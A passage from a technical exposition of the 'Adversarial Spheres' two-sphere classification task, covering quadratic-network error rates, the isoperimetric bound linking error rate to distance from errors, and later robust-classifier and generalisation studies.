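In a network that has learned the task, w is positive and b is negative, because the logit has to be negative near the centre and rise with the norm. If all the αᵢ are positive, the boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-width 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The rotation doesn't affect the probabilities, since a rotated random point on a sphere is still a random point on that sphere.

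The network classifies a point as "outer" when the sum S = Σ αᵢzᵢ² exceeds 1. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so S is a weighted average of the coefficients αᵢ. Its maximum is the largest coefficient, reached at the two points where the corresponding axis meets the sphere. The network therefore makes errors on the inner sphere if and only if some αᵢ is above 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R² = 1.69, so the minimum of S is 1.69 times the smallest coefficient. Errors exist there if and only if some αᵢ is below 1/R², or about 0.592.

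The network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ lies between 0.592 and 1, meaning the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. The ideal rule, with its threshold at 1.15, corresponds to αᵢ = 0.756 for every i.

### The error rate from the central limit theorem

To find the error rate on the inner sphere, we need the probability that S > 1 at a random point. Draw n independent standard normal numbers uᵢ and set zᵢ = uᵢ/‖u‖. Multiplying both sides of S > 1 by ‖u‖² turns the condition into Σ αᵢuᵢ² > Σ uᵢ², or

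X = Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

The awkward division by ‖u‖ is gone, and X is a sum of independent terms. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so X has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance v = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no few of them dominate it. The error rate is then approximately

μ(E) ≈ Φ(m/√v).

The same argument works on the outer sphere, with αᵢR² in place of αᵢ and errors where the sum is negative.

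The main text of the 2018 paper has two small errors in this formula. It gives the standard deviation as 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², leaving out the square root, and it drops a minus sign in the last step. The derivation in the appendix is correct.

### A network with every coefficient wrong

Suppose n = 500, with 250 coefficients equal to 1.1 and the other 250 equal to 0.492. All of them lie outside the permitted range. The coefficients of 1.1 produce errors on the inner sphere, and those of 0.492 produce errors on the outer one.

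Each coefficient of 1.1 contributes 0.1 to the mean, and each coefficient of 0.492 contributes −0.508, so

- m = 250 × (0.1 − 0.508) = −102,
- v = 2 × 250 × (0.1² + 0.508²) ≈ 134, so √v ≈ 11.6,
- m/√v ≈ −8.81, and Φ(−8.81) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The estimated error rate is about 6 in 10¹⁹, and the rate for the outer sphere is nearly the same. The formula as printed would give 78 percent. The network is this accurate because the errors in its coefficients cancel. The average coefficient is 0.796, in the middle of the permitted range. A typical point spreads its length so evenly over the 500 axes that S is within a few hundredths of that average.

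The errors are nevertheless fairly close to typical points. Let p be the share of a point's squared length that lies along the 250 axes with coefficient 1.1. On the inner sphere S = 1.1p + 0.492(1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.836. A typical point has p = 0.5, give or take 0.03. The shortest way to raise p is to scale up the first 250 coordinates by one factor and scale down the rest by another. Raising p to 0.836 this way turns the point through 21 degrees, a straight-line distance of about 0.37, or about a quarter of the typical distance between two random points.

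### How far to trust the estimate

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that an error rate of 10⁻¹⁹ lies far out in the tail of the normal curve, where the central limit theorem guarantees little about the estimate's accuracy. The estimate closely matched the measured error rate whenever errors were common enough to count, but they could not say how accurate it was when errors were rarer. They also tried to prove an upper bound on the error rate with concentration inequalities, which limit how often a sum falls far from its mean, but the bounds were too weak to be useful.

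The error rate in the example above can be calculated exactly because the coefficients take only two values. An error occurs when the sum of the first 250 squares is more than 5.08 times the sum of the other 250. The ratio of these sums follows the F distribution, which gives an error rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁴. The estimate was therefore too high by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵.

The estimate can also be much too low. In a network with 499 coefficients at the ideal value of 0.756 and one at 5, the large coefficient dominates the tail, and a point is misclassified whenever its coordinate along that axis exceeds 0.24 in absolute value. The table compares the two methods on the inner sphere for three networks with n = 500.

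| Coefficients | Normal estimate | Exact error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 at 1.1, 250 at 0.85 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 250 at 1.1, 250 at 0.492 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| one at 5, 499 at 0.756 | 4 × 10⁻³⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first row agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' observation that the estimate is good where the error rate is large enough to measure. The other two rows mean that their estimates for very accurate networks could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. *Density Function of Weighted Sum of Chi-Square Variables with Trigonometric Weights* (2024) reports the same pattern for a related sum, which follows the normal curve closely at its centre but differs greatly from it in the tails.

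X follows a generalized chi-square distribution. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (Das, 2024) provides software that can compute its tail probabilities down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and below. Given the 500 coefficients of a trained network, this software could replace the normal estimate with a better one.

The correction also raises the maximum average distance allowed by the theorem relating error rate to distance, from about 0.39 at an error rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ to about 0.53 at the exact rate.

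### The constrained search is power iteration

On the quadratic network, we can follow the sphere-constrained search exactly. Starting from a point on the inner sphere, the search tries to raise S. The derivative of S with respect to zᵢ is 2αᵢzᵢ, so a gradient step replaces each coordinate zᵢ by

(1 + ηαᵢ)zᵢ,

where η absorbs the constants. The search then divides all the coordinates by a common number to restore the norm. Every coordinate grows before the rescaling, but those with larger coefficients grow faster. After k steps, the ratio of coordinate i to coordinate j has changed by the factor ((1 + ηαᵢ)/(1 + ηαⱼ))ᵏ. This factor grows exponentially if αᵢ > αⱼ, so the point moves towards the axis with the largest coefficient.

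On the outer sphere, the search lowers S instead, and the multiplier is 1 − ηαᵢ. For small steps, the coordinate with the smallest coefficient shrinks the least, so the point moves towards that axis. Both searches therefore end where the network is most wrong, if it is wrong anywhere.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling it is power iteration. The matrix here has eigenvalues 1 + ηαᵢ on the inner sphere. If the program normalises the gradient, η varies from step to step, but the axes stay the same and the vector still converges to the same one. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that projected gradient ascent of this kind becomes ordinary power iteration as the step size grows without limit, because the new point then depends only on the gradient. Small steps reach the same axis more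 slowly because the eigenvalues 1 + ηαᵢ are nearly equal when η is small.

In the example with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.492, a step of length 0.01 at a typical point is mostly radial, and rescaling undoes that part, so the point moves only about 0.0036 along the sphere. The search takes roughly 130 steps to reach the first error, compared with 37 if the whole step ran along the surface. All 250 coordinates with the larger coefficient grow by the same factor, so the search happens to follow the shortest path, and its estimate of the distance, 0.37, is correct apart from a slight overshoot.

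On the inner sphere, the quadratic network's loss has no local peaks below the global maximum, so a search can't get stuck at one as it can with a ReLU network. If some of a point's squared length lies along an axis with a smaller coefficient, shifting a little of it to the axis with the largest coefficient always raises S. The search can fail only if the starting point's coordinate along that axis is exactly zero, and a random start has zero probability of this. A search that runs long enough without finding an error therefore proves that there is none on that sphere.

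Checking a quadratic network doesn't require the search, since the singular values of W give the same answer directly. Faster methods exist even when only products with the matrix are available. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, compared gradient ascent with power iteration, saw no obvious reason to prefer gradient ascent, and recommended the Lanczos algorithm, which generally converges much faster than either.

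### What training finds

Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1000 hidden units on the 500-dimensional task, using the same procedure as for the ReLU network. When trained on fresh random points at every step, it ended up making no errors, because all 500 coefficients were between 0.592 and 1. High dimension alone therefore doesn't force a trained network to make errors. But this network had a large advantage, because its boundary can be an exact sphere, while a ReLU network's can't.

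They then repeated the training with a fixed set of one million examples. The resulting network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but this time most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range, so it still misclassified some points on the spheres.

Of the 500 coefficients, 394 were wrong, and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻¹¹. (The caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives the training set size as 100,000 examples instead of a million.) *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ for the same experiment, alongside a distance of 0.18 that comes from the ReLU network. The normal estimate is too unreliable at this level to give either error rate much weight, but the count of wrong coefficients doesn't depend on it.

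The shape and orientation of an ellipsoid in n = 500 dimensions take n(n + 1)/2 = 125,250 numbers to describe, so a million training examples provide only about eight for each number. Many ellipsoids separate the training data perfectly, and most need not fit between the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke use a similar count to suggest that an attacker who sees only the network's labels should be able to succeed with a number of queries proportional to n².

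In the most telling experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started with a network that made no errors. They chose its weights so that every coefficient was in the permitted range, but the network was not yet completely confident. It gave "outer" a probability of 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer. They then trained it as usual. The average loss on test data fell, while the worst-case loss rose rapidly and more and more coefficients left the range. After 1000 steps, the search could find errors.

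The first thousand steps of training, at 50 points each, use only 50,000 examples, so the network can hardly have memorised its million training points by then. A more likely cause is the randomness of the updates. The lengths of the 50 points in each update are by chance spread slightly unevenly over the axes, so the update pushes some coefficients up and others down.

### Why the average loss permits wrong coefficients

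Training does little to correct those pushes, because the average loss barely depends on any single coefficient. If one of 500 coefficients rises from 0.796 to 1.1, it creates an error at each end of its axis, but S at a typical point of the inner sphere rises by only 0.304/500, or about 0.0006. The distance from 0.796 to the boundary at 1 is more than 300 times that increase.

We can also work out the cost of getting every coefficient wrong. The logit equals c(S − 1), where c = −b sets how confident the network is. If the coefficients of the perfect starting network were all equal, its two probabilities imply that they were about 0.757 and that c was about 26.5. Now compare two networks with this value of c:

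- In the first, every coefficient is 0.796. The network is perfect, and its average loss over the two spheres is about 0.0046/2 = 0.0023.
- In the second, half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.492. S now varies from point to point, with a standard deviation of 0.019 on the inner sphere and 0.032 on the outer. The average loss is about 15 percent higher.

Increasing c by 3 percent cancels this penalty. The second network then has a slightly lower average loss than the first, although all of its coefficients are wrong. The average loss can therefore stay low when a network becomes more confident on typical points but much worse elsewhere.

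The same increase in confidence also raises the loss at the worst points. Where an axis with coefficient 1.1 meets the inner sphere, the logit is 0.1c in favour of the wrong label. At c = 26.5 the loss there is about 2.7, and it grows almost in proportion to c. The average loss can therefore fall while the worst-case loss rises during the same training run.

A spread in the coefficients still raises the average loss a little when c is held fixed. With endless fresh points, this small penalty acts consistently while the random pushes average out, which probably explains why the network trained on unlimited data became perfect. In a fixed training set, some directions are over-represented by chance, and the resulting pushes don't average out however long training lasts.

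### Accuracy without most of the inputs

A quadratic network can be very accurate even if some of its coefficients are zero. The matrix W has one row for each hidden unit, so it has at most h nonzero singular values. If h is smaller than n, at least n − h of the coefficients are zero, and the network's output doesn't depend on the corresponding directions. Such a network can't be perfect, because a point on the outer sphere that lies entirely in those directions has S = 0, and the network labels it "inner".

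These points are extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with 1000 hidden units on spheres in 2000 dimensions, so it had half the units that a perfect network needs. Its estimated error rates were still 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer sphere.

"Adversarial Spheres" also analyses an even simpler model, which adds up the squares of the first k inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The total averages k/n on the inner sphere and 1.69k/n on the outer sphere. Its standard deviation is at most about √(2/k) of its average, or 5 percent for k = 760. The threshold can be set about 26 percent above the inner average and 26 percent below the outer one, so the model rarely makes a mistake. Since the variation depends mainly on k, the fraction of inputs the model needs for a given error rate falls as n grows.

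Gilmer and colleagues report that with 3000 inputs, a model that uses only half of them can reach an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. By their formula, a model that uses only 38 percent of its inputs still has an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ with 3000 inputs, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 2000. Either rate is too low to detect with a test on 20 million random points. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, used such ignored directions to move inputs from one sphere to the other without changing the network's output.

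## Theorem: how the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error

The networks described so far almost never make an error, yet typical points are fairly close to an error. Theorem 5.1 of the 2018 paper shows that this combination does not depend on how a network is built or trained. On a high-dimensional sphere, most points are close to any set of errors that is not extremely small.

### The statement

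Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Take any classifier whose accuracy on the inner sphere is at least one half and less than 1. Then

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n),

where the O stands for "at most some constant times". The constant turns out to be practically 1 when errors are rare.

The numerator grows very slowly as errors become rarer, from 2.33 at an error rate of 1 percent to 4.75 at one in a million. The denominator grows with the dimension n, so at a fixed error rate the errors come closer to typical points as n rises. The theorem depends only on the classifier's error rate, so E can have any shape. On the outer sphere the same bound holds with all distances multiplied by 1.3.

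(As printed, the bound fails at an accuracy of exactly one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. A classifier that gets one hemisphere wrong in 500 dimensions has an average distance of 0.018. The formula derived below covers this case too.)

### Why a cap is the worst case

To bound d(E), we use the fact that, among sets of a given measure, a spherical cap (the part of the sphere on one side of a plane) stays farthest from the rest of the sphere. For example, if land covers 1 percent of a globe, most places are far from land when it forms one round continent at the pole, but almost every place has land nearby when it is scattered in small islands.

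The isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. Let E_r be the set of points within distance r of E, and let C be a cap with the same measure as E. Then μ(E_r) ≥ μ(C_r) for every r. *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (Barnes, Özgür and Wu, 2018) states the inequality for angles and cites a 1951 book by Paul Lévy for it. Straight-line distance increases with angle, so the inequality also holds for the distances in d(E). *Dimension-uniform Connectivity Laws and Hitting Times for Spherical Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) states it directly in that form.

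This inequality holds for each r separately, whereas the theorem concerns an average. The proof sketch in the 2018 paper skips the step between the two, but it is short. The mean of any quantity that is never negative equals the integral, over all r from 0 upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds r. A random point is farther than r from E with probability 1 − μ(E_r), so

d(E) = ∫ (1 − μ(E_r)) dr ≤ ∫ (1 − μ(C_r)) dr = d(C).

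A cap therefore has the largest average distance of all sets with its measure.

Barnes and colleagues also prove a stronger result for very large n. It concerns the neighbourhood of all points within some fixed angle of a random point, where the angle is wide enough to reach a typical cap of the same measure as E. With high probability, this neighbourhood contains at least about as much of E as it would if E were a cap. A typical point therefore has a certain quantity of errors around it, not just one.

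### The average distance to a cap

Let the cap be the set of points whose first coordinate x₁ exceeds t/√n. The shortest path into the cap from a point outside it runs straight towards the pole. Its length is very nearly the difference in height, t/√n − x₁, because nearly all points are near the equator, where the sphere's surface is almost vertical. For example, the exact distance from the equator to a cap that starts at height 0.104 is 0.1041.

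The sketch in the 2018 paper mistakenly multiplies the difference in height by √2, which would make this distance 0.147. This doesn't affect the theorem, because O notation ignores constant factors, and the curve that Gilmer and colleagues compared with their networks omits the √2. The sketch also has Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) in place of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)), which reverses the sign.

In high dimensions x₁ behaves like Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The cap then has measure 1 − Φ(t). A point with Z < t is at distance (t − Z)/√n, and a point with Z > t is already in the cap, at distance zero. Averaging over Z gives

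d(C) ≈ (1/√n) ∫ (t − z)φ(z) dz = (tΦ(t) + φ(t))/√n,

where the integral runs over all z below t and φ is the normal density. The term tΦ(t) is t times the probability that Z is below t. The term φ(t) appears because −zφ(z) is the derivative of φ(z). When errors are rare, Φ(t) is close to 1 and φ(t) is close to 0, so d(C) is practically t/√n. Since t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)), this is the bound in the theorem.

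The normal approximation is the only step that isn't exact in principle. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a bound by Diaconis and Freedman on the resulting error in any probability. For one coordinate in 500 dimensions, the bound is 4/496, or 0.8 percentage points, and the paper improves it by a factor of more than two. Even the improved bound is too large to be useful for error rates of one in a million. *Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks* (2026) proves that the exact density of a coordinate u is proportional to (1 − u²)^((n−3)/2). With this density, the share of the sphere above height 0.104 is 0.99 percent instead of 1 percent, and the share above 0.208 is 1.3 in a million instead of 1.6. At the error rates that matter here, the largest possible average distance changes by only about 0.001.

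*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the corresponding inequality for normally distributed data with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, which requires no approximation. The median distance to the error set is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill one side of a plane. Setting σ = 1/√n gives the formula for the sphere.

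Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proves a bound for a much wider class of distributions, with explicit constants. The average distance to the nearest error is at most σ(√(2 log(1/μ)) + √(π/2)), where σ measures the natural spread of the data and is about 1/√n on the unit sphere. This bound is looser because it is more general. For an error rate of 1 percent in 500 dimensions, it gives 0.19, nearly twice the distance to a cap.

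### The bound in 500 dimensions

For each error rate, the table gives the largest average distance to the nearest error that a classifier can have on the inner sphere, according to the formula for a cap.

| Error rate | t | Largest average distance, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.28 | 0.059 |
| 1 percent | 2.33 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.166 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.213 |
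| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.233 |

A cap that holds 1 percent of an ordinary globe's surface starts at a latitude of about 79 degrees, and a random point on the globe is on average 1.19 radii away from it. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, and a cap with the same share of the surface starts only 6 degrees from the equator.

When n is 500, doubling the average distance from 0.104 requires cutting the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of about 6,000. Keeping the distance at 0.104 as n goes from 500 to 5,000 requires an even larger cut, from 1 percent to about 1 in 10 trillion. In general, the error rate must shrink exponentially with n to keep the distance fixed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* constructs a robust classifier for the two-sphere task that meets this requirement, since the fraction of each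 sphere on which it may fail shrinks exponentially.

We can also apply the formula to the ReLU network whose errors were 0.18 away on average. A cap at that distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the sphere. The test on random points put the network's error rate below about 3 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times less, and a cap that small would be at least 0.22 away. The network's errors are therefore spread more widely over the sphere than a cap would be. A poor search can't explain this, because a search can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

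### Sixty networks compared with the bound

The theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error but doesn't show how close trained networks come to that limit, so Gilmer and colleagues measured it. They trained 60 networks on the task in 500 dimensions, with four runs for each combination of three architectures and five training-set sizes. The architectures were the ReLU network with two hidden layers, the much larger one with eight, and the quadratic network. At several points during training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from a million random samples and the average distance to the nearest error from 100 sphere-constrained searches.

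The measured distances were close to the largest possible for all three architectures. Gilmer and colleagues were surprised that such a large ReLU network behaved so much like the quadratic network, and took it as evidence that the decision boundaries are geometrically similar.

Some points lay slightly above the curve, which the theorem forbids. The measurements are noisy enough to explain this:

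- The distances to a cap vary from point to point with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so an average over 100 starting points is uncertain by about 0.0045. That is 4 percent of 0.104.
- A network with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 makes about ten errors on a million points, give or take three. This uncertainty shifts the curve by about 0.003 at that error rate.
- The search may miss the nearest error, which always makes the distance look too large.

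The last of these adds bias as well as noise. A weak search would make a network look closer to the bound than it is, so the true distances may lie somewhat further below the curve than plotted.

The quadratic network also falls short of the bound because of its structure. It squares its weighted sums, so it gives x and −x the same label. Its errors therefore come in opposite pairs and can't form a single small cap. A random point is on average 0.104 from one cap that holds 1 percent of the sphere, but 0.080 from the nearer of two opposite caps that hold 0.5 percent each, which is 24 percent less. A quadratic network with a 1 percent error rate probably can't get much closer to the bound than 0.080.

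The most accurate networks are missing from the plot because, once a network makes fewer than about one error in a million, the sample often contains no errors and there is no error rate to plot. The comparison therefore covers networks that are early in training or trained on little data, and leaves out the networks that first made the two-sphere task interesting. For the ReLU network with errors at a distance of 0.18, the upper limit on the error rate implies that this distance is at least a fifth below the bound. This is only one network, but it is a reason not to assume that the close agreement holds at much lower error rates.

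### Does robustness require fewer errors?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the theorem and these measurements that the only way to defend against small perturbations on this dataset is to reduce the error rate significantly. Part of this follows from the theorem, since a classifier needs a lower error rate to exceed the bound on average distance to the nearest error. If it gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong, no training method can raise that distance above 0.104 without also making it more accurate.

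A low error rate does not guarantee that errors are far away, though. Suppose a classifier is wrong only in a thin belt of points within 5.6 billionths of one equator. Its error rate is 1 in 10 million, for which the theorem's upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error is 0.233. The actual average is only 0.036, because that is how far a random point is from the equator on average. Making the belt thinner can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but the average distance stays at 0.036.

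This classifier could also become much more robust without becoming more accurate. If the same amount of error formed a cap instead of a belt, the nearest error would be more than six times as far away. The claim that only a lower error rate can improve robustness therefore applies only to networks already on the bound. The ReLU network, whose nearest errors are at a distance of 0.18, has some room for improvement at its present error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues found far more room on handwritten digits.

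Under the theorem, an error rate as high as 4 in 10,000 still allows an average distance of 0.15 to the nearest error, which is the margin of the perfect rule. Any network that passes a test on 20 million points has a far lower error rate.

The distinction between a necessary and a sufficient condition also resolves an apparent conflict with work on images, where researchers had found that training for robustness tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Ford and colleagues point out that there may be a hard limit on robustness at each error rate, but classifiers may still be far enough below it to gain robustness while losing accuracy.

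### How close errors lie to correct points

Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that most errors of a reasonably accurate model are "adversarial" relative to some data point, meaning that a small change would turn them into correctly classified points. This does follow from applying the same inequality to the correctly classified points instead of the errors.

The correct points have measure 1 − μ(E). Among sets of that measure, a cap has the smallest neighbourhood, and this cap extends from the south pole to height t/√n. The points within distance r of it reach to a height of about t/√n + r. The errors that are farther than r from every correct point therefore have a measure of at most about

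1 − Φ(t + r√n).

For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, t is 5.20. With r = 0.05 and n = 500, the sum in the brackets is 6.32, and the measure is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 0.13 percent of the errors, so about 99.9 percent of them lie within 0.05 of a correct point. The average distance from an error to the nearest correct point is at most 0.008. At an error rate of 1 percent, at least 97 percent of errors still lie within 0.05 of a correct point.

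As a network's error rate falls, a typical correct point can be farther from the nearest error, but a typical error must be closer to a correct point.

Gilmer and colleagues also say there is no hope of finding a characteristic of adversarial examples that reveals tampering. This is plausible on the sphere for an attack that stops at the first error. The attack ends at the edge of the error region, and a randomly sampled error is usually just inside that edge. Both are close to correctly classified points, so that closeness doesn't distinguish them.

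The theorem doesn't extend this to errors from a search that continues until the loss stops rising. In the quadratic network with one coefficient of 5 and 499 of 0.756, the large-coefficient coordinate of a random error on the inner sphere is typically only about 0.01 beyond the threshold of 0.24. A search that continues to the maximum of the loss ends with that coordinate at 1 or −1 and all others at zero, which makes the point easy to distinguish from a random sample.

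### Perfect classifiers

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, though people often misread it as showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable on the sphere. As the error rate goes to zero, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) grows without limit, and the bound stops restricting d(E). If E is empty, there is no nearest error and d(E) is undefined. Dohmatob states the more general theorem explicitly for classifiers that are not perfect.

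The two-sphere task has perfect classifiers, such as the rule with its threshold at 1.15 and the quadratic network trained on unlimited data. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) applies the argument about caps to this task only for classifiers whose error rate is at least some positive number.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* misreads the 2018 paper in this way, but it also contains the correction that an ideal classifier has no adversarial examples if each one must be wrong according to its own true label. Some theorems for other data do cover perfect classifiers, but they define adversarial examples differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the sphere bound for "any classifier" with an accuracy above one half and doesn't exclude an accuracy of 1. At an accuracy of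 1, the formula gives an infinite distance, so the bound is true but doesn't limit the distance.

A network can make errors too rare to find by random sampling. Because its output is continuous, even one confident error makes its error rate positive. The theorem then applies, but the bound may be very weak. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of about 10⁻³⁰ allows an average distance to the nearest error of 0.5, more than a third of the typical distance between two random points.

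## Later experiments on the two-sphere task

Thresholding the norm at 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly, but choosing that rule requires already knowing that only the norm matters. Finding a robust classifier from samples alone, using a general method, is harder. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, by Garg, Sharan and colleagues, presented such a method in 2018, based on the distances between data points.

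### Separating the spheres by pairwise distances

The squared distance between two points with norms r and s is r² + s² − 2rs·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. In high dimensions cos θ is nearly always close to zero, so the distance is close to √(r² + s²). This is 1.41 for two inner points, 1.64 for an inner and an outer point, and 1.84 for two outer points. With n = 500, the standard deviation of each distance is only 0.03 to 0.04.

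Garg and colleagues take N training points from each sphere and join every pair closer than T = √2 + 2ε, where ε = (R − 1)/8. For R = 1.3, ε is 0.0375 and T is about 1.49. If n is large enough, this joins all the inner points to one another and leaves every outer point isolated, so the graph has N + 1 separate pieces.

The method then uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges. The eigenvectors of this matrix with eigenvalue zero are constant on each connected piece of the graph, so there are N + 1 of them. The method uses them to compute N + 1 features for any new point, and these depend only on which training points the new point is joined to. A new inner point is joined to the whole cluster, and a new outer point is joined to no training points. All inner points therefore get the same features and all outer points share a different set, so even a linear classifier can separate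 them.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − N²e^(−Ω(n)) over the choice of training set, where Ω(n) means "at least some constant times n". The features are then constant on each sphere, except on a fraction of at most Ne^(−Ω(n)), and they stay the same if an attacker moves the point by up to ε. Such a move changes each distance by at most ε, which is too little to add or remove an edge when every distance differs from T by more than ε. Oddly, the guarantee gets weaker as N grows, because there are more pairs for which it can fail.

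The paper reports no experiment on the spheres, and its proof requires a very high dimension. The proof assumes that no two inner points are more than √2 + ε ≈ 1.45 apart, but in 500 dimensions about 11 percent of pairs are farther apart. With 1,000 training points per sphere, the dimension must be roughly 9,000 before all half a million inner pairs are likely to be within that distance.

The idea itself works in far fewer dimensions. Averaging the squared distances from a point x to the 1,000 inner training points gives 1 + ‖x‖² − 2x·m, where m is the mean of those points. Random unit vectors largely cancel, so m has a length of about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. The average therefore lies between 1.93 and 2.07 everywhere on the inner sphere, and between 2.60 and 2.78 everywhere on the outer one. A threshold of 2.35 classifies every point on both spheres correctly.

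The concentration that makes this possible also exposes trained networks to adversarial examples. A random point has a small coordinate in every fixed direction, so it lies close to any error set that isn't extremely small. The dot product of two data points is small for the same reason, so the distance between them depends almost entirely on their norms. The average distance therefore hardly varies with direction, unlike the boundary of a network that makes errors.

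A classifier that uses distances can still fail. Garg and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on the outer sphere because outer points are usually closer to inner points (1.64) than to each other (1.84). To be classified correctly, a typical outer point would need a training point within about 28 degrees, which in 500 dimensions takes more than 10¹⁶⁰ training points.

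### A robust classifier built from an accurate one

Głuch and Urbanke took a different route in 2019. They start from any accurate classifier f, without looking inside it, and build a robust one in two steps:

1. Cut the space at random into cells less than 0.3 across, so that no cell contains points from both spheres.
2. Give each cell the label that f gives to most of the data in it.

A cell gets the wrong label only if f mislabels at least half of its data, so if f has error rate δ, the new classifier has an error rate of at most 2δ. A small perturbation can change the label only if it crosses a boundary between cells. Głuch and Urbanke construct the cells by spreading centres over the space, putting them in random order and drawing one random radius. Each centre's cell contains the points within that radius that are not already in an earlier centre's cell. The probability that a boundary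 passes within ε of a given point is then at most a constant times εn.

Let η be the share of points from which an attacker can reach a wrong answer by moving up to ε. For a chosen η, the construction guarantees an ε of about (η − 2δ)/n. Głuch and Urbanke compare this with the best possible classifier that also has an error rate of at least δ. That classifier's errors would form a cap, and they estimate that widening a cap by ε multiplies its measure by (1 + ε)ⁿ. By that estimate, the ε their construction guarantees is smaller than the optimum by a factor of about log(η/δ)/(η − 2δ), which doesn't depend on the dimension.

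That is too favourable at ordinary error rates, because the estimate of how caps grow is roughly right only for caps whose measure is exponentially small in n. In 500 dimensions, the estimated growth factor (1 + ε)ⁿ reaches 10 at ε = 0.0046, but a cap covering 1 percent of the sphere has to widen by 0.047 to cover 10 percent. At a fixed error rate, the required widening shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n, so the true loss factor is larger by about √n.

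The guaranteed distance is also tiny in absolute terms, about 2.5 millionths in 500 dimensions with the constants in the proof, a flawless f and η = 10 percent. The vote couldn't be run on real samples either, because there are more than 10²⁶⁰ cells this small and almost all of them would be empty. The construction is interesting because it applies to any two well-separated classes, but averaging distances is far better for the two-sphere task.

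### Training points moved onto the other sphere

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) also used the two-sphere task to study a question about learning theory in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Their spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1000 dimensions. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points. The error rate on new random points was small and fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of training points.

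They then moved every training point only 0.1 straight inwards or outwards, onto the other sphere, and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were more than 60,000. In a slice through two training points, the decision boundary bulges around each point and passes beyond the other sphere. In a slice through two random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres. A random test point almost never lands in one of these bulges because it is between about 1.4 and 1.6 from nearly every training point.

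This matters for uniform convergence, a standard tool for proving that a model generalises, or does about as well on new data as on its training data. The trained model depends on its training data in a complicated way. Uniform convergence avoids analysing that dependence by simultaneously bounding the gap between the true error rate and the error on a sample for all the models that training might produce and nearly all samples.

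Let S be the training set and S′ the set of moved points. Since the data are uniform on both spheres, S′ is exactly as likely to be drawn as S. The network trained on S has a true error rate near zero but an error of 100 percent on S′. Any bound that covers both this network and S′ must be close to 1, which makes it uninformative. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of possible training sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every model, and each training set has its own bad counterpart. Restricting the bound to models with tiny error rates doesn't help either. Nagarajan and Kolter limit the claim to two-sided bounds on the gap between training error and true error, and they leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

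Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the failure to the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds to its result. In a ReLU network without biases in any layer, multiplying the input by a positive number ρ multiplies the output by ρ, so the output has the same sign all along a ray from the centre. Such a network gives x and 1.1x the same label, so it is right exactly half the time.

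For infinitely wide networks with an output bias and no other biases, Bachmann and colleagues prove that

f(ρx) = ρf(x) + (1 − ρ)c,

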